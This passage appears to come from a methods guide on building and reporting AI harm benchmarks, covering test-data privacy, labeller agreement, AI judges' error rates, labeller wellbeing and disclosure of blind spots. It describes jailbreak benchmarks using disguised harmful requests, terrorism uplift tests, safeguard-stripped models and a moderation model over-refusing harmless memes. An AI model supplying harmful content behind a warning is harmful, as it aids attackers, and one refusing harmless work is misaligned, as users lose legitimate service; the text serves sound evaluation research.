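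The licence for *Harm or Humor* covers only what the researchers added, such as labels and documentation. The jokes and pictures keep their original terms. More than half of the images came from an earlier dataset that its creators share only on request, so Sharshar and colleagues release their labels for those images and direct users to the creators for the pictures. For some other material without an open licence, they rely on fair use, an American copyright doctrine. Fair use may protect against a photographer's copyright claim, but the person in the photograph may still have a claim under data protection law.

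Sharshar and colleagues also promise to remove material from future releases if a rightsholder or content owner asks, but the person pictured in a meme is often neither. Someone whose photograph became a joke has more reason to want it removed than the person who added the caption, so a removal policy should explicitly cover requests from anyone an item shows or describes. The policy also needs a contact address that will still work after the students who built the dataset have graduated.

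The Bluesky researchers chose gated release for non-commercial use. Their stated reason is the explicit and graphic content of the posts, not privacy, and they note that they used only public data. Gated release should still reduce the number of people who can search the dataset for someone they know. But it does not protect people whose posts the researchers quote word for word in the paper, which anyone can read. A team that restricts its dataset for privacy reasons has to take the same care with the examples it publishes.

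Personal data can also come from the people who label the items. LENS gives each labeller a coded identifier, so the team can track the quality of their work without publishing names. *Harm or Humor* had only seven volunteer labellers and gives the group's breakdown by gender, education, nationality and ancestry. Readers need some of this information to judge the labels, but in such a small group a colleague might be able to identify a labeller from it.

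### When privacy makes a test less representative

Researchers sometimes need data about the people whose privacy is most at risk. Raji and colleagues tested commercial face-analysis services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 each of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Clarifai's service identified gender correctly in 86% of the photographs overall, but accuracy was 19 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. A test with few darker-skinned women could not have measured that gap reliably.

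Building the test put more of the privacy risk on the groups it was meant to help. Raji and colleagues drew their photographs from a collection in which 82% of the images with a known ethnicity showed white people and 7% showed Black people. To make the groups equal, the researchers had to take a much larger share of the photographs of Black celebrities than of white celebrities. They warn that efforts to include a neglected group can turn into exploitation, and cite a start-up that obtained access to the faces of millions of Zimbabweans through a deal with the government, without asking them.

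Raji and colleagues would have preferred to ask everyone for permission, but they had no practical way to reach the celebrities. Letting people opt out would have done little, since many would never learn that they were in the dataset. Each removal would also change the test and make its scores harder to compare over time. Leaving people out also creates gaps in what the test covers. The youngest person in the set is 14, and the researchers attribute the lack of children to legal restrictions on exposing them online, so the test does not measure how the services treat young children.

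Synthetic faces would keep real people's photographs out of the test set, but they may not represent those people well. An image generator trained on few photographs of older Black women may draw them with too little variety, so a service could do well on those pictures and still fail real women. This objection is strongest when the system under test judges faces, voices or bodies. It is weaker for written threats, where the harm lies mostly in the words, but it still applies to dialect and slang, because a team that invents messages from a community it does not belong to may stereotype how people there talk.

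Researchers can check whether invented test items reflect real material by also testing the system on a small, unpublished set of real material from a group of people who gave informed consent and were paid. If the system's error rates on the two sets differ substantially, the public benchmark misrepresents the problem for that group.

### What "contains no personal data" can mean

A team that generates its test items can say that it did not mean to describe anyone, but it cannot prove that no item matches a real person. A generated story about a named teacher in a small town may fit someone who lives there, by coincidence or because the model has repeated a news report. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an image moderation benchmark built from public sources, states only that its team did not "intentionally collect" personal user data. The team promises to review any privacy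 concern that emerges after release and to remove or revise the record where appropriate. This wording is easier to defend than a claim that the dataset contains no personal data, but it describes only what the team intended.

A statement about personal data is stronger if it lists the team's checks. The team can search for each full name together with its place and occupation, and for any unusually specific sentence. It can also replace phone numbers with ones that regulators reserve for fiction, and remove details that the test does not need. The team should publish the date of the checks and the number of items it changed. Searches cannot find a private conversation that a model has memorised, so the team should claim only that it found no personal data.

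### Building the coercive-control set

Licensing real conversations would not work well for the team studying coercive control. Each thread contains personal data about both partners, so a survivor who offers her messages cannot consent for the man who wrote the rest of the thread, and asking him could put her in danger.

The team therefore writes its own threads. Survivors and refuge workers describe typical patterns, and the writers use a detail only if it has come up in several unconnected accounts. For example, they could include a demand for a photograph of everyone at the table if three people had mentioned something similar. They would leave out an unusual punishment that only one woman described, even if it made the most convincing item, because her former partner might recognise it and realise that she had spoken to researchers.

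Before release, the survivors who advised the team read the threads and point out anything that seems too close to their own lives. They can catch resemblances that no search engine would find. The team also asks people from different communities whether the messages sound natural, and rewrites those that do not. It can then publish the threads with this note:

> We wrote every conversation in this dataset and copied none from real messages. Survivors advised us on common patterns and checked the final text. In November 2026, we searched for distinctive names and phrases and replaced four. If you recognise yourself or someone you know, you can write to us and we will review the item, whether or not you own any rights in it.

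## What must people check by hand before a failure is reported, and what does it cost them?

A reported failure depends on three judgements. Someone decides what an item is, someone decides whether the system's response was wrong, and in a large test an AI judge repeats the second decision thousands of times. People need to check all three, because a mistake in any one can make a sound system look faulty or hide a real weakness.

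The amount of work depends on the system being tested. A moderation service returns a verdict such as "flagged" or "allowed", so comparing it with the item's label is almost enough to tell whether the service failed, and researchers mostly need to check the labels. A chatbot writes free text, so researchers must either read every reply or find out how far they can rely on a model to do it. There may be thousands of replies, some of them disturbing.

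### Is the item what its label says?

Labelling mistakes distort the results most when a system performs well. Suppose researchers label 200 message threads as controlling, but 10 of them are harmless. A system correctly allows those 10 and wrongly allows 10 others. The researchers record 20 misses, half of which are labelling mistakes. If the system had wrongly allowed 100 threads instead, the same 10 mistakes would account for only 10 of 110 recorded misses.

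Written guidelines reduce such mistakes, particularly if they fix the order in which labellers work. Lu and colleagues gave labellers a worksheet for the image moderation benchmark RuleSafe-VL. The labellers first recorded the evidence visible in the image and its text, then marked which rules applied, and then decided the outcome. They were not allowed to assume anything about a user's intentions, identity or history. When two labellers disagree, a worksheet like this shows the step at which their answers first differed.

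The labellers also practised on a shared set of cases, discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines before the main labelling began. Lu and colleagues left these cases, which the labellers had already discussed, out of their agreement figures.

People should label items independently, because those who discuss an item first agree more often without being more likely to be right. In RuleSafe-VL, two experts separately broke the policies of several social media platforms into single rules and described how the rules affect one another. A third expert then settled their disagreements, a step known as adjudication.

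Lu and colleagues used less human labour on the benchmark's 2,166 cases, each of which pairs an image with a text. Two AI models judged every case twice, and experts adjudicated the 1,161 cases in which the four answers differed. The experts confirmed the majority answer in 651, revised the label or settled a tie in 440, and removed 86. Accepting the models' majority vote would have left hundreds of doubtful labels. Because the models can make the same mistake, the experts also audited a random 300 of the unanimous cases.

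Labellers need a "cannot tell" option. RuleSafe-VL marks 58% of its cases as undecidable without more information about the audience or purpose. Lu and colleagues included so many to test whether AI models detect when information is missing. The team studying coercive control needs the same option for threads that could come from either a controlling partner or a worried one. If labellers have to choose, some labels will be guesses, and the team will count a service as wrong when its answer doesn't match them.

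The choice of labellers also affects the ratings. Kirk and colleagues cite one study in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did, and another in which labellers who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. Labellers with similar backgrounds may agree and still be wrong. For coercive control, a refuge worker and a content moderator would make a better pair than two doctoral students from the same laboratory.

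Researchers can also ask new experts to take the finished test. Two experts answered 450 RuleSafe-VL cases that they had not adjudicated, using the same instructions as the AI models. They averaged 88.9 out of 100 at judging whether a case contained enough information to decide, while the best AI model scored 64.5. These are macro-F1 scores, which give each possible answer equal weight. The 24-point gap is good evidence that the models fail at something people can do. If the experts had also scored about 65, faulty labels or instructions would have been the more likely explanation.

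### How to measure agreement

Two people who label items at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two labellers that corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items they agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

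Suppose two people label 200 message threads:

| | Second labeller: harmful | Second labeller: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **First labeller: harmful** | 90 | 15 |
| **First labeller: harmless** | 15 | 80 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 threads, so pₒ is 0.85. Each calls 105 threads harmful (52.5%) and 95 harmless (47.5%). Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 0.525² + 0.475² of the threads, or about 0.501. Therefore:

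κ = (0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.70

The same raw agreement can mean much less when harm is rare. Suppose both labellers call five threads harmful and 165 harmless, and each calls another 15 harmful that the other calls harmless. They agree on 85% of the threads, but each calls only 20 harmful. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa falls to about 0.17. When one labeller calls a thread harmful, the other agrees only a quarter of the time. Harm is usually rare in samples of real posts, and a paper that reported only "85% agreement" would not show this problem.

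For RuleSafe-VL, the two experts reached a kappa of 0.75 when sorting rules into types and 0.76 when describing how the rules relate. Lu and colleagues call this substantial agreement and also publish where the experts differed. Most disagreements about rule types involved two neighbouring categories, the setting in which people see an image and the reason somebody posted it. That detail is more useful than the kappa because the next team can use it to decide which definitions to rewrite.

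Researchers should calculate kappa from the labels assigned before adjudication, because adjudication leaves only one label per item and nothing to compare. They should also report how many items they dropped. A team could reach an excellent kappa by removing every item that annotators disagreed on, but the remaining obvious cases would be a poor test for subtle harm.

### Is the response really a failure?

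People have to read a chatbot's reply to the end before they call it a failure or a refusal. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) describes a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. Its staff graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 AI models to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused fully in 57% of replies. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. Software that searches for refusal phrases might have counted both groups as refusals, for a refusal rate of 72%. Tech Against Terrorism was right to count the second group as failures, because the user got what they asked for.

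The organisation also checked whether the replies gave any uplift. It ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the model's reply. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, accuracy matters as well, because a confident but wrong reply doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Only a specialist can check accuracy, since a general reader can see that a reply is detailed but not whether it is correct. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one reply on these weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online.

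Even a careful grader loses information if the only choices are pass and fail. A chatbot that repeats a well-known fact and one that writes a usable plan can receive the same mark. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79%) use the share of passes or failures as their main or only result. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those have a principled basis for their levels, such as an industry standard. In the others, the levels come from the researchers' judgement or an AI model's labels, or have no stated basis. If a scale from 1 to 5 is unexplained, readers can't tell whether a 4 is twice as bad as a 2.

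MLCommons has started to score the parts of a failure separately. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open-weight models keep refusing harmful requests when the requests are disguised. Each reply gets one score from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and another for how much practical help it gives. For most types of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation. A reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it therefore fails, and the separate scores show that it failed because of the help it gave.

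Nine people independently judged the same 40 replies. They agreed more on whether a reply was a violation (0.88) than on whether it treated the act as acceptable (0.54) or on practical help (0.63). Different scores can lead to the same verdict, so people could disagree on the scores and still agree on the verdict. Maple and colleagues don't name the statistic behind these figures, so readers cannot tell whether it corrects for chance.

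### Does the judge agree with people?

An AI judge with modest error rates can create the appearance of a blind spot where hardly any failures exist. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies and 20 of them (2%) are real failures. The judge misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of acceptable replies:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real failures** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
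| **Acceptable replies** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The researchers would report a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true one, and about 73% of the flagged replies would be false alarms. Acceptable replies far outnumber failures, so even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than correctly flagged failures. An accuracy figure would not reveal the problem, because the judge is right about 94.9% of all the replies.

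If researchers know both error rates, they can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

In this example that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate. But when failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the team believed the rate was 6% instead of 5%, the formula would give 0.8%. The correction also cannot identify which of the 67 flagged replies are real failures, so people should read all of them before naming a system or quoting a reply.

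They also need to read some of the replies that the judge passed. A random sample of 100 of these 933 replies would include at least one of the two missed failures only about one time in five. They can use such a sample to detect a judge that often misses failures, but not to prove that the judge misses none.

MLCommons found much larger errors in its own judge. Maple and colleagues report that the judge passed 16.4% of the replies that people had called violations and flagged 37.9% of those that people had called safe. They tuned it to miss as few violations as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms. That is sensible for a developer screening a model before release, because a false alarm only means some extra reading, but false alarms are much more serious when researchers plan to accuse a company in public.

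These error rates cannot describe the benchmark's replies as a whole. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of all safe replies, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of replies overall, even if none had been a violation. It flagged only 18.65% of the replies to disguised requests and 11.08% of the replies to plain ones. The hand-checked replies were probably harder to judge than average. They came from only 15 prompts, and the full test may contain many more plain refusals, which are easy for a judge to recognise. The published error rates therefore cannot be used to correct the published failure rates. To make that correction, a team would need to measure its judge on a random sample of replies from the actual test.

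The human labels also have a weakness, because a single person labelled 819 of the 859 replies after the nine reviewers had agreed so well on the first 40. When the judge disagrees with that person, nobody can tell which of them is wrong. Labelling every reply twice would have taken 1,718 readings, and MLCommons used 1,179. A smaller first exercise with fewer people would have freed much of the time for a second reader.

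Maple and colleagues accept that the failure rates are imprecise, but argue that the judge is stable enough to rank models against one another because it makes the same errors on all of them. This holds only if the judge errs equally often on every model. They acknowledge that its errors may vary with the length and format of a reply, so a model with an unusual style could get a worse grade than it deserves. For the next version, MLCommons plans a larger set of human labels with adjudication and a redesigned judge.

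### How much can a small sample show?

Even when every label and verdict is correct, a small test gives an imprecise failure rate. The MLCommons benchmark has 24 prompts for each type of harm. If a model fails on three of them, its failure rate is 12.5%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error that works well with small samples, runs from about 4% to 31%. With 30 failures in 240 prompts, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 9% and 17%.

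A result with no failures is uncertain too. A model that fails on none of 24 prompts could have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Two models with zero and three failures might have the same true rate, although a table would show the first as perfect.

Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically give a single figure with no confidence interval, so readers have to work out the uncertainty themselves. They also object to calling the figure a "probability" of unsafe behaviour and prefer "observed frequency", because it applies only to the prompts in the test, not to everything users might ask.

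A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. MLCommons chose its prompts from those that had already produced an unsafe reply from at least two of 12 models, so they are not a random sample of harmful requests, and no interval can correct for that. Near-duplicate prompts also make the interval misleading. If a team writes 24 prompts by rewording six, a model that fails on one will probably fail on its rewordings, and the real margin of error will be wider than the one the formula gives. The team can account for this by treating each group of rewordings as a single unit when it calculates the interval.

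### How a pass mark shapes a headline

In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published the results of a larger test. It sent more than 130 AI models hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make, and three in five models failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 on the organisation's benchmarks or gave a single complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

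Under the second rule, a model that almost always refuses will probably fail if the test is long enough. As an illustration, suppose a model gives such an answer to 0.5% of requests and the test contains 300 independent items on mass-casualty subjects. The chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

With 60 items, the same model would fail only 26% of the time. A longer test can therefore produce a worse headline result even if the models haven't changed, so "three in five failed" cannot be compared with a result from a test of a different length.

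The choice of models also affects the figure. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that models altered to remove their safeguards failed every test. One version of Meta's Llama scored 97 out of 100 before it was altered and about 3 afterward. The headline figure apparently counts altered and original models together. If, for example, 40 of 130 models had been altered, an overall failure rate of 60% would mean a rate of about 42% for the other 90. Altered copies are a danger because anyone can download them, but readers may think the headline is about the chatbots they use.

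There is still a good case for a strict rule. In an average, 299 refusals offset one dangerous answer, which makes no sense if that answer could help somebody kill many people. Someone with that aim can also keep asking, and needs to succeed only once. A single confirmed dangerous answer proves that a model's guardrails can fail, however small the sample.

By contrast, Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. In their example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. Hateful requests made up 0.14% of a large collection of real conversations and sexual ones 5.93%. By their formula, the model would fail to refuse a hateful request in about 0.007% of conversations and a sexual one in about 0.9%, though they print the second figure as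 0.12%.

This approach suits harms that are common but limited in each case. It would make help with mass murder look negligible, because almost nobody asks for it. A benchmark of mass-casualty risks should therefore use a strict rule. The researchers should publish the number of dangerous answers and the number of items beside each verdict, so that readers can distinguish a model that gave one dangerous answer from one that gave a dangerous answer to every item. They should also report altered models separately.

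A strict rule also requires more checking by hand. Suppose a model never gives a dangerous answer, but the judge wrongly flags one reply in a thousand. Over 300 items, the model would still have a 26% chance of failing. Since a single flagged reply can decide the result, at least two subject experts should read it independently before anyone reports a failure. This takes little time, because most models that fail narrowly have only a few flagged replies.

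Rules based on single answers can also miss a failure that develops over a conversation. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that a chatbot that refuses technical help may still weaken a person's doubts or make them feel that someone takes their plan seriously. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* announces a benchmark for such conversations, which the organisation is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation. Graders will have to read whole exchanges, which takes longer than looking for one forbidden answer.

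### What the checking does to people

The evidence that harmful material can damage the people who work with it comes largely from jobs other than benchmark labelling. Kirk and colleagues base their warning about vicarious trauma on earlier studies of groups such as journalists, people who handle eyewitness footage and content moderators. Many of these people see worse material than a benchmark contains, and they see it for years. The risk to someone who labels items for a few weeks is probably smaller, but nobody can work out from these studies how many items a person can safely label in a day.

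Before labelling begins, the people who search for and sort candidate images can also see much more disturbing material than the finished dataset contains. RuleSafe-VL drew on about 28,000 candidate images, including scenes of violence, injury and cruelty to animals, for a benchmark of 2,166 cases.

Better checking increases the burden on reviewers. A second independent label doubles the number of times each item is viewed, and adjudication adds a third viewing of the most difficult ones. An AI judge reduces the hours but not necessarily the distress. In the example of 1,000 replies, two people who each spent two minutes on every reply would work about 67 hours between them. If they read only the 67 flagged replies and a random 100 of the others, they would need about 11 hours. They would still see 18 of the 20 real failures, but more than a quarter of the flagged replies would be harmful,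 compared with one in 50 among all the replies, so a team that planned breaks by the hour would underestimate the strain.

Kirk and colleagues recommend a briefing before work begins, so that people know what they will see and why. At least one member of the team should have experience with this kind of material, or the team should first review earlier research thoroughly. Nobody should do the work alone. During the project, senior researchers should check in often and offer private conversations and an anonymous way to give feedback, because some people will not tell their supervisor that they are struggling. This support is harder to arrange for workers hired through an online platform, whom the researchers may never meet.

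They also advise teams to limit exposure. Programmers can build and test software with dummy text and load the real items only when they need them. Labellers cannot avoid the material, but a team can choose methods that require fewer labels. A team could write its own daily limit into the schedule before work starts, so that nobody has to ask for a break as a deadline approaches.

Kirk and colleagues also want psychological support available throughout. They acknowledge that a counsellor may cost more than an ordinary laboratory can afford, and suggest university services or free public resources instead. They recommend that the whole team meet at the end to discuss what was harder than expected. This advice is sensible, but it comes from prior work and their own knowledge of typical projects, not from a trial, so it is unclear which steps prevent the most harm. They also concede that, as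 researchers at well-resourced Western institutions, they cannot claim to have centred the views of the underpaid people who do much of the labelling.

The team studying coercive control faces a harder choice, because the people best able to label its threads may also find them the most painful to read. None of the threads is graphic, but a survivor could recognise her own marriage in dozens of them. The team has two trained labellers read every thread and gives survivors only those the two disagree on. If the labellers agreed on 85% of 400 threads, survivors would read 60. The survivors are paid, work in small batches, and can skip a thread or stop without giving a reason. The dataset records which threads a survivor reviewed, so users can check whether a service's results differ between those threads and the rest.

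## Does publishing a blind spot help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a confirmed failure can warn developers, customers and users, but attackers can read the same paper. Publication probably helps defenders more if developers can fix the failure soon and attackers could easily have found it themselves, but helps attackers more if a fix is slow or impossible and they would otherwise have missed it. Security researchers call the relative advantage of the two sides the offence-defence balance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats how to steer that balance towards safety as an open question.

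### How true information can do harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Several of the types in Bostrom's list apply to benchmarks:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen or, in a benchmark, the exact messages that a service misses.
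- An idea hazard comes from a general idea. A reader who learns that moderation services overlook control without threats may need no examples to take advantage of it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out a promising method, even one already in print. Wrongdoers have many possible methods to try, and a benchmark can spare them the search.

Bostrom observes that the better people focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. A blind-spot benchmark fits that description. However, Bostrom only catalogues the harms of information and does not weigh them against its benefits. He even suggests that the best response is often to ignore the hazard. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

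A hazard matters only as far as publication adds to it, which is why uplift is the right thing to estimate. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the release of AI models that also suits test results. For any group of people, after a time *t*:

uplift = usefulness × e^(−rate × *t*)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries would obtain an equivalent capability without the release at a rate of 0.95 a year, and ordinary defenders at 0.70. The exponential term is the chance that a group still lacks the capability, which after one year is 39% for an adversary and 50% for a defender. If the capability is equally useful to both, release adds more to the defender.

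Opportunists, by contrast, may find blind spots on their own at a rate close to zero, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a release. These rates are assumed rather than measured, but the formula shows that "attackers could have found it anyway" may be true of only some groups.

### The case for publishing

The failure already harms people, whether or not anyone writes about it. This premise is strongest when the harm needs no attacker, as with the apology letters in *Same violence, different answer*. Publication can help the women who ask for such letters even before a developer acts. The paper suggests that organisations supporting survivors include chatbots in safety planning, alongside phones and online accounts.

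The case for publishing is weaker when a failure causes harm only if someone deliberately exploits it. Nobody may have used it to harm users yet, and a paper could give someone the idea.

Wrongdoers may already know about the blind spot. A controlling partner can see that his messages arrive and his account stays open, so he doesn't need a benchmark to learn that the service hasn't stopped him. In software security, it now seems common for people to find the same bug independently. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Bagnall (2026) estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that developers of the file-sharing software Samba receive more than one report of perhaps a third of valid security bugs.

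Another contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* reported about a dozen bugs to one large project and heard of no duplicates. If a third of that project's bugs had duplicates, the chance of this would be less than 1%. Rediscovery rates therefore probably differ between projects, although someone who reports a bug first may never hear about later reports.

These figures may not carry over to blind spots. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, the duplicate bug reports come from researchers who run the same AI tools on the same code. Researchers who all run the usual tests will not find the same blind spot this way, because those tests miss it.

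Some wrongdoers could exploit a weakness but not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this the "Goldilocks zone" and argue that publication helps the people in it most. They discuss GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students rebuilt it to show that withholding was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many people can recreate a system from a paper, but far fewer could have had the original insight. Similarly, anyone can repeat a simple test of a moderation service once a researcher has thought of it.

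Researchers sometimes also defend publishing by saying that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think this argument should not count, since every team could use it as an excuse. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Another argument for publication is that developers and customers can't respond to a failure they haven't heard about. A team can tell a few developers privately, but it can hardly reach every dating site or charity that uses their products. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies may be the most likely to discover a problem themselves, in which case they learn little from a warning. If a product on sale has a failure, the company hasn't fixed it, but it may not know about it. If it knows and has done nothing, publication may still help by leading customers to put pressure on it.

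Publication also lets outsiders check the result and work on repairs, but they have more reason to look for further failures. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that exposing a new weakness makes for a clearer paper than proposing a defence, because a later attack may defeat the defence. Several teams could therefore respond to a published blind spot by finding more failures before anyone tries to fix any.

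Secrecy can also damage research. Bostrom uses the term "norm hazard" for the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of truthful reporting, and notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. A company whose product has failed a test has a commercial reason to call the result too dangerous to publish.

### The case against publishing

Publishing a blind spot makes it easier to find. The hard part is usually thinking of it, after which a few messages are enough to confirm it. Keeping the test items private therefore removes less of the risk than one might expect.

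The Linux kernel documentation asks people who publicly report bugs found with AI not to share the reproducer, a file or set of steps that triggers the bug. This works well when building a reproducer takes skill, but offers little protection when a reader would need only a minute to write a message that triggers the failure. But if the weakness is already obvious to anyone who uses the service, publishing it saves an attacker almost no effort.

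A comparison of named systems shows wrongdoers which one misses the most. They are less likely to learn this from experience, because a man who uses one dating site knows what that site tolerates but not how five moderation services compare. *Safety-Flag* concedes this risk, but a site choosing a moderation service needs the same comparison.

Attackers may also act before developers can. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) explains that coordinated disclosure protects users by giving the defender a temporary information advantage. AI agents now weaken that advantage, because they can find the same flaw independently and have cut the time needed to exploit a known one. Keeping a flaw secret therefore protects users for less time than it used to, but publishing it before a repair also exposes them sooner. For a harm such as coercive control, exploitation needs no software, and an abuser who reads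 about the blind spot could change his behaviour the same evening.

Once a result is published, no one can make it secret again. Commey's model therefore includes a separate one-time penalty for open release. Because a team that waits can still publish next month, a short delay is reasonable when the risk is unclear. But this is a poor argument for staying silent indefinitely, since the harm users suffer during the delay can't be undone either.

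### What changes the answer

Shevlane and Dafoe compare different fields and give the most weight to how easily developers can repair the weakness. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks, remove the flaw completely and distribute the patch automatically, so disclosure often favours defence. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 that the master-key systems used in many large buildings were insecure, the only complete remedy was to replace them.

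Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research more often resembles the locks. Criminals who imitate a chief executive's voice exploit people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publication will increase misuse more than it prevents it. But they leave out the wider benefits of open research, so their conclusion does not settle whether to publish.

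It also applies less directly to blind-spot benchmarks, which expose a weakness in an AI system rather than in the society around it. A developer can change a hosted chatbot for all its users at once. In *Same violence, different answer*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the apology, so other developers can reasonably aim for the same result. The coercive-control study does not show that moderation services can fix their blind spot. A service that reads one message at a time might need a new design, more computing power and permission to look at earlier messages.

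Severity alone doesn't determine whether to publish because, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, greater potential harm increases both the possible benefits and the possible harms of disclosure. But it also makes a wrong estimate more harmful. If one more successful attack could kill many people, even a small uplift to attackers may be too much, because the team cannot learn from the mistake and correct it.

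A failure that affects many AI systems threatens more people, so a warning can do more good. But each company then has to fix its own system, and attackers can move to whichever company is slowest to fix theirs. If only one product has the flaw, one fix is enough, and customers can switch to a competitor in the meantime.

Knowing about a blind spot helps attackers little when they lack something else they need, such as a laboratory or rare materials. A controlling partner already has a phone and access to his victim, so he may lack only the knowledge of what a service misses. That knowledge will change his behaviour only if fear of detection was restraining him. Many abusers probably never think about moderation, but one who has already lost an account might.

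Publishing a blind spot has less benefit and adds less risk when a model's weights are open. A repair does not reach copies people have already downloaded, but anyone with a copy can already test it privately for as long as they like. Commey models sophisticated adversaries as also able to remove an open-weight model's default safeguards. Such adversaries learn little from a benchmark, though it may still help less skilled ones.

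### When ethics statements claim that benefits "outweigh" risks

Many papers that expose a weakness answer this question in one sentence. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) tested an OpenAI model on 500 memes from a public dataset of hateful and harmless ones, and the model refused to process 144. They accept in their ethics statement that the findings "could theoretically be exploited" but assert that openly reporting such flaws "outweighs the misuse risk". They estimate neither the benefit nor the risk. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the weakness "easily exploitable", which is hard to reconcile with a risk that is only theoretical.

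The paper's results would have supported a better defence. If refusals count as flags, the model wrongly flagged 104 of 362 harmless memes but let through only 12 of 125 hateful ones. (The paper describes these figures as excluding refusals, but they add up to 487, its total with refusals included.) Someone who wants to spread hatred would learn little from the paper, because the model's main fault was blocking too much. This defence does not cover someone who wants to get other people's harmless posts blocked, and the ethics statement should have addressed that risk.

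Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that adversaries could use the data NVIDIA released with its moderation model to infer where the boundaries between categories lie, to design jailbreaks (prompts that get round a guardrail), or to train models that generate or disguise harmful content. These misuses are specific enough to test, for example by measuring whether people who have studied the data get more harmful content past the moderator than people who have not.

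Singh and colleagues report no such measurement and don't estimate how much the release helps defenders. They advise users to treat the data as a "sensitive artifact", but they made open release under permissive licences a design requirement, which leaves them little control over how people handle it. They withheld some data for licensing and privacy reasons, not to prevent misuse. Their statement is still the better of the two, because a reader can see which risks they accepted.

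A bare claim can also rest on a good reason that the researchers don't develop. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces where software developers use AI models with security flaws, and its team writes in the ethics section that they published "because the benefits outweighed the harms". All the models in the study already carried public security warnings, which limits how much the study helps attackers. But it also adds information about how developers build those models into their products, and the team needed to assess the risk of publishing that.

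Weak ethics statements are common in neighbouring fields. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) surveyed research on the security of language technology and found that most papers did not mention misuse and some described their work as carrying no risk. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Of these, 57% acknowledged that others might misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete step to prevent it. Four papers (7%) explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers protected their own experiment.

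Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks, so these percentages do not directly describe blind-spot research. One of them coded all the papers, although two AI models repeated the coding and both researchers reviewed the conflicts. Most of the papers also predate the stricter rules security conferences have introduced for 2026. USENIX Security now requires authors to identify who could benefit or suffer, weigh the effects and state why they went ahead. They must also describe their safeguards or list the risks that remain. A researcher could still satisfy this rule with unsupported judgements, but reviewers would at least have specific claims to question.

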